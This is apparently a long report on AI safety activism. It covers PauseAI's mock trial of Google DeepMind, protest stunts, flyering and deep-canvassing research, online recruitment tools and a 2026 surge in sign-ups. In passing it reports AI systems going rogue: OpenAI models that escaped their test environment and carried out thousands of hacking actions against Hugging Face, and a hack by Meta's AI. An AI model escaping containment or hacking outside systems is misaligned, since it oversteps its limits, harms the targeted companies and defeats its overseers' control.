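Groups often send the press their own photographs, which helps when no press photographer turns up. But the outlet still writes the headline, which can make readers less supportive instead of more. In an experiment on Extinction Rebellion's protests in Britain, sample BBC coverage and activists' own social media posts both made people more supportive of activism, while sample Daily Mail coverage made them less supportive.

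### The trial of Google DeepMind

Extinction is hard to depict because it hasn't happened, and most people's images of it come from films. PauseAI avoided this problem on 30 June 2025 by holding a mock trial of Google over an allegedly broken promise instead. Volunteers played the judge and jury outside DeepMind's London office.

PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) sets out a case against Google that people can follow without believing in superintelligence. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google pledged to test its models rigorously and to be open about who else was involved in the testing. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a testing report. A month later it published a short document that didn't mention outside evaluations, and it later added a vague reference to "external testers". PauseAI asked Google to define "deployment" clearly, to say when it would publish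 safety reports for future models, and to name the agencies and outside groups that tested each one.

The trial took place on the Monday after a weekend conference, which kept the cost down because supporters from abroad were already in London. PauseAI offered accommodation to up to 50 of them. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025) said the protest should attract the attention of the public, the media and British politicians. A few dozen people came to what PauseAI called its biggest protest yet.

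The local paper barely mentioned the accusation of broken promises. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* opened with the warning that everybody could be wiped out, and its headline quoted Louis Bergman, a supporter from Philadelphia, saying "It's going to turn out bad". The article mentioned the Seoul promises, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro or any of the three demands. Business Insider did better, putting the accusation in its headline. PauseAI could have improved its chances of getting the local paper to focus on the accusation by asking everyone who spoke to reporters to start with the missing report.

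Two months later, 60 British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter that made the same complaint. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) ran with an agency photograph whose caption named DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. So the letter got international coverage without a picture of the trial. The trial may have helped PauseAI sharpen its argument, but there is no sign that it influenced the signatories.

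### Faces, glasses and chalk

Campaigners who are mainly worried about present harms have subjects that are easier to depict, because the companies, their products and their owners already exist. At the March Against the Machines on 5 December 2026, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion used giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug's founders are Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor for films.

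The heads helped news of the march spread. Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, mentioned them in the second sentence of a report for a British socialist newspaper. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, described them the next day to Telugu-speaking readers of an Indian site that mostly covers film and politics.

The two reports differ on what the marchers wanted, though. Royle's is largely about data centers, including one that 35 people had come by coach from north Devon to oppose. Kumar's stresses lost jobs and inequality. A caricature of a billionaire suits almost any complaint about technology companies, which is useful for a coalition, but nobody could guess from it that Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies. The choice of faces also shows how much a stunt depends on whom people already recognize. Anthropic, OpenAI and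 Google have the strongest models, but far fewer people would recognize a papier-mâché head of one of their chief executives.

In July 2026 the group Everyone Hates Elon altered an advertisement at a London bus stop in which Kylie Jenner promoted Meta's AI glasses. IBTimes UK's *London Bus Stop Poster Brutally Mocks Kylie Jenner and Meta's AI Glasses* (2026) reports that the group was warning about privacy and the possibility of an "always on" recording feature. This kind of stunt is efficient because Meta had already supplied the celebrity and the design. But the group didn't have permission, and altering someone else's poster can lead to a criminal charge.

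Chalk messages are an even cheaper stunt. On the evening of 28 February 2026, people began chalking the sidewalk outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters after the company signed a contract with the Pentagon. Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* (2026) published 96 photographs of what it called a small protest. One message, "OpenAI is nothing without its values", echoed a slogan that OpenAI's employees had used in 2023 when they wanted Sam Altman back as chief executive. Employees walking over it would recognize the reference, which outsiders would probably miss. Another message read "Show the contract", so any photograph of it included the protesters' demand.

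Projections are popular with other campaigns, but there doesn't seem to be a well-documented one by an AI safety group. They need little more than a powerful projector, a large wall and darkness. In September 2025 the British group Led By Donkeys projected images of Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein onto Windsor Castle during Trump's state visit. News media around the world showed the pictures, and the police arrested four people. The projection worked because viewers knew both faces and the story that connected them. An AI safety group that projected the name of an unpublished safety report onto an office wall would first have to explain what the report was.

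### Rogue agents in pink vests

A protest in Bellevue, near Seattle, combined the two kinds of concern. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, protesters dressed as rogue AI agents in hot pink vests danced into the lobby of OpenAI's building. They carried balloons and whistles and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". The organizers included the Oil & Gas Action Network and QuitGPT, and the protest was part of a national series of actions focused largely on data centers.

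GeekWire's *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* compared the protesters to a community acting troupe. It quoted an X user who thought this was possibly "the most unserious protest of all time", and reported that the New York Post called it "cringeworthy". GeekWire still counted the national coverage as a win for the protesters. The article used photographs supplied by one of the groups.

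That is fair if the aim was attention. GeekWire's readers also learned why the protesters had dressed up, because the article explained that the models had carried out about 17,600 hacking actions over four days. Someone who saw just a photograph would have learned only that people in pink vests disliked OpenAI. The protesters also wanted to draw attention to data centers, energy use and the AI race, but the vests and the song had little to do with those issues.

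### Cow costumes on a Copenhagen bridge

The closest thing to a test of costumes is *The Nordic Experiment*. On three afternoons, Duncombe and Harrebye (2018) stood on a busy Copenhagen bridge and campaigned for a meat tax, alternating between ordinary and creative methods.

On the first day, one performer gave a political speech and then rapped the same information. Observers noted more attention and interest during the rap. On the second day, four petitioners asked passers-by for signatures, first dressed as cows, with loud fart noises to represent methane, and then in their own clothes. About 28% of the people they approached in costume signed, compared with just under 17% of those they approached in their own clothes. On the third day, the team handed out 160 ordinary flyers in 27 minutes. They handed out the same number in 19 minutes when they wore costumes and used a more provocative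 flyer, with heaps of real dung on the bridge. The police came, and the city's biggest tabloid led with the story.

An increase from 17% to 28% would be very valuable to a volunteer collecting signatures. But the 11-point gap is unlikely to be luck only if the petitioners made at least about 110 approaches in each outfit. They also changed the banner and the noise along with their clothes, so the result can't be credited to the costumes alone. The flyer times are weaker evidence, because the camera meant to count passers-by failed and the bridge may have been busier during the second round. Duncombe and Harrebye are experienced creative activists, and they ran the test for only three days in one city.

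The result could well carry over to recruiting on the street, where a campaigner's main problem is that people walk past. One woman told the team, "Had you just been standing here you would have made no difference." But the cow costumes were also part of the argument, because cows were the source of the methane. AI groups would find that hard to copy. The systems they fear are software running in data centers, while a person dressed as a metal robot looks like a film character.

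### Climate art in Paris

Signing a petition on a bridge doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed, but a study of climate art in Paris comes a little closer to measuring opinions. For *Does activist art have the capacity to raise awareness in audiences?* (2019), the psychologists Sommer and Klöckner questioned people who had just seen one of 37 artworks around the 2015 UN climate summit. Pacific Standard's *How Art Can Inspire Viewers Toward Climate Action* puts the number of viewers at 874 and reports that the most effective works drew attention to the problem and also offered hope of a solution.

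Klöckner and Sommer (2021), in *Visual art inspired by climate change*, analysed the same data again, this time with 883 responses. Viewers rated on seven-point scales how strongly a work made them feel emotions such as hope, anger and anxiety, and how much it made them think about climate change. Those with stronger feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, reported thinking more, and those who thought more gave climate policy a higher priority. The link between thinking and policy priority was stronger among people who were less interested in the environment, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to reach the unconvinced.

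Klöckner and Sommer say that these are correlations. Someone who already wants climate action may also be more willing to reflect on a sculpture about it. The study had no comparison group of people who had seen no art, and 71% of the viewers had a university degree. The artworks differed in the feelings and thoughts they were associated with, but support for climate policy did not vary meaningfully between artworks. It should have varied if some works had been much more persuasive than others, though with about 24 viewers per work, the study could have missed modest differences.

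Larger works were associated with more negative emotions and fewer positive ones, and works with something personal to identify with were associated with more reflection. Klöckner and Sommer tested many features to find these patterns and warn that some may be due to chance, so the evidence is too weak to justify Pull the Plug making its heads smaller. The finding about hope has somewhat more support. For *Climate change communication, adaptation, and mitigation through the arts*, Moula, Natsi and colleagues (2026) searched 16,508 records and found only 16 eligible studies. They report that audiences preferred awe-inspiring depictions of nature to art that lectured them. AI stunts nearly always show a villain or a danger. A group could instead have two volunteers dressed as the American and Chinese presidents sign a treaty outside an embassy, so that photographs of the stunt show a remedy.

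### Looking silly and looking dangerous

People may remember a stunt but forget what it was about, although Commons Library's *The Copenhagen Experiment* reports that people recalled the creative protests more vividly two weeks later and retained the information better. But only 25 people answered that follow-up survey, compared with 108 interviewed on the bridge, and those who remembered the protest were presumably more likely to reply.

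Costumes may also reinforce the suspicion that extinction campaigners got their fears from films. Eastman (2026) used the props to ridicule September's protests in this way in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. A hostile writer would have found something else to mock without the robots, so how undecided readers react matters more.

No published study seems to have tested an AI safety stunt on any audience, but Extinction Rebellion has shown one way to do it. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), the group let researchers randomly vary the wording and images of advertisements shown to more than 350,000 Facebook users. An AI safety group could randomly show users a photograph of either a stunt or an ordinary speaker, then compare how many people who saw each one signed up for an event.

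Organizers reply that being ignored is worse than being laughed at. Ella Hughes, who organized the DeepMind trial, said the company needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention". Duncombe and Harrebye go further, arguing that silliness can break down the idea that politics belongs only to politicians and experts, although one person on the bridge preferred the speech because the rap was "circus-like". Their argument is persuasive for possible recruits, since a passer-by who finds the costume ridiculous was probably not going to stop anyway, but less so for legislators who already doubt that the subject is serious. A group that wants to reach both can use costumes in the street and send people in ordinary clothes to meetings.

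Stunts that break the law or get in people's way carry a better-documented risk of losing public support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people learned about protests that were either moderate or extreme, meaning harmful to others or highly disruptive. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalizing property. Extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five. People saw the actions as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less. These effects held largely regardless of people's prior views on the issue.

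The dilemma is that the same actions are good at attracting attention. *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), from the University of Copenhagen, reports a similar pattern in newer research, in which disruptive protests raised awareness of climate change but risked a backlash. Most AI stunts so far are too mild for these findings to apply directly, since a mock trial or a giant head harms nobody. The findings are more relevant to the occupation of OpenAI's Washington lobbying office, for which police arrested 13 students in the same week as the Bellevue protest.

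## Leaflets, street stalls and conversations

Volunteers who hand out leaflets or run a street stall talk to people directly, whereas marches and stunts reach most people through the press. The volunteers can therefore ask for an email address on the spot, and they also find out what strangers think about AI.

### A few hours on the street

PauseAI's *Flyering Guide* recommends bringing at least 100 flyers and staying out for a couple of hours or more. It suggests public university campuses, where curious people with time to spare pass by at predictable hours. A folding sign at the volunteer's feet lets people decide whether to come over. The volunteer offers flyers to anyone within about six meters who isn't busy with a phone or a conversation. Most people refuse, including some who say they agree.

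The recommended opening line is "Can I get you a flyer?", because it sounds more like a favor than "Can I give you a flyer?" If someone asks what the flyer is about, the volunteer can say that experts know things about AI that most people haven't heard. Nathan Metzger, who describes himself as an introvert with high social anxiety, felt physically ill before his first outing. After about an hour he felt he knew what he was doing and began to enjoy it.

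The conversation should end with a request. In its guide for local organizers, PauseAI suggests making it specific and soon, such as an invitation to a welcome meeting at the library at seven the next evening. Flyers can list upcoming events and carry a QR code linking to a letter-writing guide. An experienced PauseAI volunteer advises bringing a clipboard for sign-ups.

Festival lines and farmers markets can also work. One organizer told attendees at PauseCon about talking to people waiting in line at a music festival, and several others planned to copy the idea. People in a line are bored and can't easily leave, so they listen better than commuters. PauseAI SF's *PauseAI Farmers Market Flyering* invited volunteers to collect petition signatures at San Francisco's Ferry Building, and four people registered.

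### Informing, persuading and recruiting

PauseAI's guides give different purposes for flyers and street stalls. The flyering guide tells volunteers to "inform, not to persuade", since many people are already worried and don't know what to do about it. The page on street stalls describes them as a way to convince people one-on-one and suggests a sign reading "AI could lead to human extinction. Change my mind.", though the flyering guide warns that mentioning extinction at the start can put people off. The guide for local organizers treats both flyers and stalls mainly as ways to find volunteers.

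A group needs to choose between informing, persuading and recruiting people, because each aim calls for a different measure. The number of flyers given out doesn't show that anyone learned anything, since many go straight into the bin. A group that wants to inform people could phone some of them a week later and ask what they remember. Measuring persuasion takes much more work, because the group would have to choose at random whom to talk to, then weeks later survey both those people and the rest. Recruitment is the easiest to measure, because the group only has to count how many people come to a meeting and how many come back.

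### The recruitment funnel

No AI safety group seems to have published counts for every step from offering a flyer to gaining a volunteer. The rates below are invented for an example in which two volunteers spend three hours on a busy campus.

| Step | Invented rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers offer a flyer | | 400 |
| Person takes it | 30% | 120 |
| Person stops to talk | 1 in 6 | 20 |
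| Person leaves contact details | 25% | 5 |
| Person comes to a meeting | 20% | 1 |
| Person becomes a regular volunteer | 25% | 0.25 |

At these rates, the group gains one regular volunteer for every four sessions, or 24 hours of work. If the recruit gives three hours a month, the group recovers that time after eight months. Double-sided color flyers can cost about $1 each, so the 480 flyers from four sessions would cost $480 per recruit. Cheaper single-sided flyers make more sense.

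Doubling any one of these rates doubles the number of recruits, so the group should work on whichever is easiest to raise, which is probably attendance. In the example, four out of five people who leave their details never attend anything, and a personal call the next day takes a few minutes. If calls raised attendance from 20% to 40%, each recruit would take 12 hours instead of 24. The cow costumes in Copenhagen raised the share of people who signed from 17% to 28%. The same proportional increase at the sign-up step would help about as much as raising attendance from 20% to 33%.

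Handing out more flyers probably wouldn't help much. A pushier volunteer might get 40% of people to take one, but most of the extra takers would be people who found it awkward to refuse, and few of them would stop to talk.

Groups could replace the invented rates with real ones fairly easily. A volunteer could switch between the two opening lines every ten minutes and count how many people accept a flyer after each. If 30% accepted after one line and 40% after the other, the volunteer would need at least about 200 offers of each to tell the difference from luck. The later steps involve so few people that chapters would have to pool months of sessions to measure them. A separate QR code for each session would also let groups count people who took a flyer and signed up at home.

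### What canvassing does to opinions

Political campaigns have tested this kind of contact far more thoroughly than AI groups have. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, calls, canvassing and advertising with nine of their own. In the last two months before a general election, contact changed almost nobody's choice of candidate. Their best guess is that it persuaded one voter in 800, and they think the earlier studies could support one in 175 at most.

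Contact worked better on ballot measures, where people vote on a policy and the ballot doesn't name a party. It moved the vote by about 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 5.0). However, 12 of the 23 estimates come from one study of mail, so the evidence is less varied than it looks. Early contact in general elections also seemed to work, moving voters by about 2 points when researchers surveyed them right away, but the effect faded in both studies that checked again later.

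Deep canvassing has longer-lasting effects. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion, listens without judging, and swaps personal stories before making any argument. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people.

The experiment on immigration shows most clearly what the stories add. Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned voters to one of three conversations:

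- In the full version, which lasted 11 minutes on average, the canvasser asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion, told a story about an immigrant, and then made arguments.
- The short version, about 5 minutes, had the same arguments but no exchange of stories.
- The placebo was a minute of talk about something else.

The researchers then surveyed the voters after about a week, a month, and three to six months, without mentioning the canvassing. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The full conversation shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical voter from the 50th percentile of support to about the 53rd. Its effect on support for inclusive policies lasted through the final survey. On average, voters who had the full conversation strongly supported 33% of the inclusive policies in the survey, compared with 29% in the placebo group.

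A rise of 4 points is small, but respectable for the time involved. It means about one more strong supporter of a typical policy for every 25 people reached, which takes roughly four and a half hours of conversation. Finding people at home takes much longer. The canvassers reached only about 30% of the voters on their lists, and the organizations had spent two months preparing.

Deep canvassing has since spread well beyond these studies. People's Action's *Deep Canvass Institute 2021-2023 Impact Report* lists 1,534 people trained and 245,838 conversations held by participating organizations. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes* (2025) reports a field experiment in which deep canvassing built support for racial equity policies, though the researchers call it "not a panacea". The Assembly reports that it also works by phone, though somewhat less effectively, and quotes Kalla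 as saying that the canvasser's own story is the most important one.

Nobody seems to have tested deep canvassing on AI risk. It may not transfer well, because the method was designed to make voters sympathize with a group of people, and no group has experienced human extinction. But many people now have a story about a chatbot, a lost job or a worried child. A volunteer could ask for that story, then explain how they came to worry about AI. The result for arguments alone suggests that AI safety volunteers shouldn't rely only on arguments.

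Even if street conversations change minds, a small group can't hold enough of them to shift public opinion. If the two volunteers in the example went out every week for a year, they would have about 1,040 conversations. They would change about 31 minds in a British constituency of roughly 100,000 people, assuming each conversation worked as well as contact in a ballot-measure campaign. They would also recruit 13 regular volunteers, which would make a real difference to a group like PauseAI UK, which has about 20 core volunteers.

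### The leaflets that didn't change diets

Animal advocates relied on leaflets for years before they had good evidence about their effects. In 2015 the group Vegan Outreach reported distributing close to 3 million, mostly on college campuses. Animal Charity Evaluators, which advises donors, strongly recommended leafleting when its analysis rested mainly on one 2012 study and anecdotes.

Animal Charity Evaluators (2017) then pooled six randomized trials and found no clear evidence that people who got a leaflet ate fewer animal products over the next few months. For red meat, the confidence interval ran from roughly a 3% decrease to a 14% increase. The intervals for poultry, fish, eggs and dairy also included zero. Because every trial had serious flaws, the group concluded only that leaflets are probably less effective than some other methods, not that they make people eat more meat. The group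 says in its *Updated Leafleting Intervention Report* that it was a mistake to wait so long before correcting its earlier advice.

The result applies only partly to AI safety groups. These leaflets asked people to change what they eat every day, which is much harder than coming to one meeting. The trials also measured diet, not recruitment, so the leaflets could have recruited a few future organizers even if they changed almost nobody's diet. Still, the result is evidence against expecting a leaflet to change behavior without a conversation. Animal Charity Evaluators also got the impression that researchers don't generally think leaflets played a large role in most social movements.

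AI groups could easily repeat the mistake, because flyers are easy to count and volunteers remember a stranger who was fascinated but don't hear from the many who weren't.

### Is AI risk easier to move than a vote?

There are good reasons to think that contact persuades people more about an AI pause than about a candidate in a general election. Kalla and Broockman argue that contact fails in general elections because voters can follow their party and have already heard the arguments they care to remember. A pause is more like a ballot measure in that respect, since neither Republicans nor Democrats have a settled position on it and many people have never heard the case for one.

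In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

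Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, nobody lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

This is weak evidence about street stalls. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and already put the risk at about 50%. They also spent an hour on it, far longer than people spend at a stall. There was no comparison group, and people who answer the same question twice in an evening may guess what the organizers hope to see. Kestin and Soares didn't survey them again later.

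Follow-up surveys matter because most persuasion wears off. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), human persuaders moved people's attitudes by 7.3 percentage points in written conversations. Five to ten months later, only 0.4 points remained, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect of AI persuaders fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If opinions about a pause are easy to change because they are unsettled, another article or advertisement can change them back just as easily.

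Building support for an AI pause is harder than building support for a ballot measure, partly because there is no set date for a vote. A ballot campaign can contact people a week before they vote, so its effect doesn't have to last long. Campaigns with far more money are also competing for the same people's attention, and parties may take sides as AI becomes a bigger election issue.

Volunteers also have less persuading to do than they might expect. If most people already think AI is moving dangerously fast, convincing one more person changes little. Before the talk at Harvard, 93% of the audience agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterward. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%. A stall may do more good by getting sympathisers to care enough to act than by converting sceptics.

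### Which arguments get people to act

Tests of messages about AI mostly find that warnings about concrete harms work better than warnings about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test on 1,063 people in which warnings about threats to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them. Warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

A larger British experiment had a similar result. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also unfairly compares the London march in February, which drew only about 300 people, with a petition that stopped a data center in a small Pennsylvania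 town and drew more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition is much easier than marching.

The experiments themselves are harder to dismiss, but they don't settle what a recruiter should say. They measure how a message affects a typical person, while a recruiter needs the unusual person who will give up a Saturday. Suppose a message about jobs makes 40 people in 100 slightly more willing to act, but none of them comes to a meeting, while a message about extinction has no effect on 98 and brings in the other two. The extinction message would get a much lower average score but work better at a stall. Nobody has published figures that would show whether this happens. People also tend to overstate their willingness to act when they only have to tick a box.

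For informing or persuading the general public, the average is the right measure, and by that measure the case for starting with nearer harms is strong. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests how a message can move from those harms to extinction. In July and August 2026, the firm tested messages on separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part. The message that worked with every group began with problems people already see, such as jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children. It then moved to the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and only then to future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how large the effect is or whether it lasts.

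### When the listener has other worries

Volunteers on the street hear these other worries constantly. The experienced PauseAI volunteer expects between a quarter and a half of people to be open to the idea that AI could cause extinction. Most of the rest won't argue, but they pay much more attention when the subject is unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. The strongest resistance comes from people who think social change is impossible. Some passers-by are hostile only because they assume the stall is promoting AI. One organizer with a petition found that people asked whether it was for or against AI, and signed immediately when they heard it was against.

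PauseAI tells volunteers not to correct people whose concerns seem too mild or beside the point. It recommends "Yes, and", a rule from improvised theater in which a performer accepts what a partner has said and adds to it. If a father says a chatbot gave his daughter dangerous advice, the volunteer can agree that this is serious and add that the company didn't intend it and couldn't prevent it. The volunteer can then ask what happens when companies can't control a much more powerful system.

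Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the concern that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found that it didn't. The 10,800 participants consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. So a volunteer can mention extinction without making the father care less about his daughter's chatbot. But the experiment didn't test whether someone worried about a chatbot will come to worry about extinction too, which "Yes, and" relies on.

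*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* objects to campaigners who give one-sided accounts of complex issues to serve their own organizations, and notes that messages about job loss and harm to children motivate people to act. The objection is fair when a volunteer plays up a harm they don't believe in. For example, someone who thinks data centers use too little water to matter shouldn't imply otherwise to get a signature. The objection is much weaker against a volunteer who sincerely worries about both jobs and extinction and says so.

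Hiding the main concern would also be bad for recruitment. A person who signs up to stop a local data center may be satisfied if the company builds it in the next county, which does nothing to bring about a treaty. If they first hear about extinction at the welcome meeting, they may feel tricked and leave. Volunteers should probably tell people what the group wants before asking them to sign up, even if they lose a few sign-ups. They could also record which worry each person mentioned and check who is still coming three months later. If people who joined over jobs stay as long as those who joined over extinction, a group can safely start conversations with jobs.

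## Online recruitment and action tools

Two volunteers at a street stall might talk to 20 people in an afternoon, while an online post can reach millions in the same time. Nearly all of those people scroll past, and organizers can't see which of them hesitated. Organizers have to give the few who respond something to do while they are still alarmed.

### From a video to a regular role

A typical recruit sees a video or a news story, looks for a group, fills in a form, joins a chat server, attends an introductory call, does one small task and eventually takes on a regular role. One PauseAI volunteer, a software developer, completed this process in about two months. He had listened to podcasts about AI during 2025. In January 2026 he found a recording of a talk by Connor Leahy at PauseAI's first conference and joined the group's chat server on Discord, where members invited him to online meetings.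 In February he went to a PauseAI conference in Brussels, where for the first time he met people who shared his fears. By March he had quit his job to volunteer full-time.

He is a rare case, and people who join a server and never return don't write about it. But his story suggests that groups should record their events. About 60 volunteers attended that first conference, and its recording was still bringing in recruits seven months later at almost no extra cost.

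Pull The Plug's sign-up form for its December march required a name, email address and postcode. A group can use a postcode to match a supporter to their MP and nearest local chapter. The form also had a box for people who agreed to hear from the group again. Anyone who leaves that box empty counts towards the sign-up total, but the group can't invite them to anything else.

On an onboarding call, an organizer explains what the group does, asks newcomers what they are good at and suggests a first task. PauseAI UK doesn't seem to have published how many people join these calls. The only figures are for sign-ups, which number in the tens of thousands, and core volunteers, of whom there were about 20 before the September surge.

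The chapter hopes to reach 10,000 dedicated volunteers, meaning people who give five hours a month, including time at events, before AI transforms the world. In a discussion of *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller put the chance of this at about 20% with the staff and funding the chapter had then, and about 50% with ten staff. If one sign-up in a hundred became that active, the chapter would need a million sign-ups.

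### What the tools do

Many people who would write to a politician don't know whom to write to or how to begin. ControlAI's contact tool asks for an address or postcode, then identifies the user's lawmaker and provides a ready-made message to send. ControlAI has said this can take as little as 17 seconds. PauseAI's email builder produces a draft for the volunteer to edit. That takes longer, so fewer people will finish, but the politician's office is more likely to get an email with something personal in it.

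Groups can also use contact tools to recruit. ControlAI can ask people who have sent one message to join its mailing list, then write to them when the next bill comes up. The list has passed 200,000 addresses. One French AI safety researcher recalled that it had about 100,000 in the middle of 2026, so it may have doubled in half a year. Not all subscribers take action. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, but the number of British subscribers is unknown, so the share who wrote can't be calculated.

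Microcommit, which ControlAI promotes, suits people who would never join a chat server. It sends them a few small tasks each week, which take about five minutes in total. ControlAI has told subscribers that acknowledging the tasks, without doing them, is enough to be part of the team. This probably stops people from dropping out in embarrassment after a busy week, but it makes the number of members a poor guide to how much they do. Someone who completed every task would give a little over four hours a year, less than Miller expects from a dedicated volunteer in a month.

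PauseAI UK built a platform, Catalyse, for people who want to do more. A volunteer can start a project there, such as a local event, a piece of research or a visit to an MP, or join someone else's. Members claim tasks and post updates, so organizers can see which tasks are unclaimed. PauseAI is considering Catalyse for its other chapters.

### Moving decisions out of Discord

Discord works well for welcoming people, since a newcomer can ask a question at midnight and get an answer, but it works badly for making decisions. PauseAI used to have a leadership team of around twenty, and different members turned up to each meeting. A decision might appear in one channel and an objection to it in another, hundreds of messages apart, so anyone who had been away for a week could easily miss both.

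After a change of leadership in December 2025, PauseAI gave decision-making to a small paid team, advised by a council of senior volunteers. The team records its work in Notion, an online workspace with searchable databases, under the rule "if it is not written down, it does not exist". A drawback of the new system is that volunteers who once helped make decisions in a chat now mostly give advice. But a group with chapters in so many countries would struggle to manage without a written record.

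By mid-2026 PauseAI was also setting up a contact database like those sales teams use. Volunteers will log each message to a politician or journalist and any reply. This should stop two people from sending the same MP different requests in one week, and should keep contacts from being lost when the volunteers who made them leave.

Volunteers could also use the log to learn which messages work. Suppose they randomly split 200 offices into two equal groups and sent each group a different version of an email. If one version led to 20 meetings and the other led to 5, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, and every chapter could switch to the better version.

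### The surge of September 2026

Reports of AI systems hacking companies had been mounting for weeks before large numbers of people began signing up to PauseAI UK. WeMove Europe's August petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), described a hack by Meta's AI as the third time in a few weeks that an AI system had "gone rogue".

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing irresponsibly toward AI that improves itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger also estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed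 with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the posts had 169 million views by 13 September. That was 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike got when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. The press soon brought the story to people who don't follow AI, and Hindustan Times called Coxon "the Face of AI Safety" in the headline of *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026).

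PauseAI UK then gained tens of thousands of sign-ups, according to Foot, who gave no exact number and didn't say whether these people had joined a mailing list, registered as volunteers or signed something.

Nobody seems to have published how many of them did anything more. The best evidence is the London rally in November, which at most about 5% of them can have attended. Others may have written to their MPs or joined local groups instead.

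The chapter couldn't have spoken to every newcomer individually. If 20 core volunteers had split 20,000 newcomers evenly, each would have had 1,000 to welcome, which would have taken 250 hours at 15 minutes per call. Group calls with 50 newcomers each would have been feasible, at 20 calls per volunteer, but only if someone had already planned them.

PauseAI's leaders had anticipated this problem. In June they argued that a movement has to build capacity before a sudden opportunity arrives, and said that newcomers were already joining faster than the federation as a whole could take them in. They then had money only until October, though a donation was expected to extend that by about two months. Gates argues that underfunded groups can develop a "scarcity mindset" and fail to act when they might have a large impact.

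The news must explain most of the surge's size and all of its timing. PauseAI UK had been making much the same argument for three years, and its organizing can't have become many times better in one week. Coxon and Hubinger could also speak as people who had worked on the systems they were warning about, which no campaigner could do. There is no sign that PauseAI prompted either of them to speak.

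Prior organizing helped determine where people alarmed about AI went. PauseAI is named after its demand, so anyone who searches for a way to pause AI is likely to find it. Without PauseAI, some of these people would have found ControlAI or signed a petition instead, so the movement gained fewer people than PauseAI UK did.

PauseAI could test how much its organizing mattered by comparing sign-ups across countries, since Coxon's posts reached Britain, Germany and Spain at the same time. If countries with older and larger chapters got many more sign-ups per million people, organizing probably helped. The comparison would be rough because the posts were in English and Britain already had more AI news, but PauseAI could make it using only its own records.

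### Does a small act lead to a larger one?

Most of the people recruited in September had taken one easy action. Campaigners hope that an easy action makes people see themselves as supporters and prepares them for a harder one. Critics say people may instead click, feel they have done their part and stop, which they call "slacktivism".

*The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) found that whether a small act of support leads to further help depends on whether other people can see it. In one experiment, passers-by at a university were offered a free poppy, which Canadians wear to remember dead soldiers. Some wore the poppy, others received it in an envelope, and a comparison group got nothing. Farther down the corridor, someone asked each of them to donate to veterans. Those with a hidden poppy gave 86 cents on average, those wearing one gave 34 cents, and the comparison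 group gave 15 cents.

The proposed explanation is that a visible act satisfies people's wish to look good, so they have less reason to do more. A private act instead reminds people of their values, which they then try to live up to. The difference between visible and private acts shrank among people who already felt closely connected to the cause.

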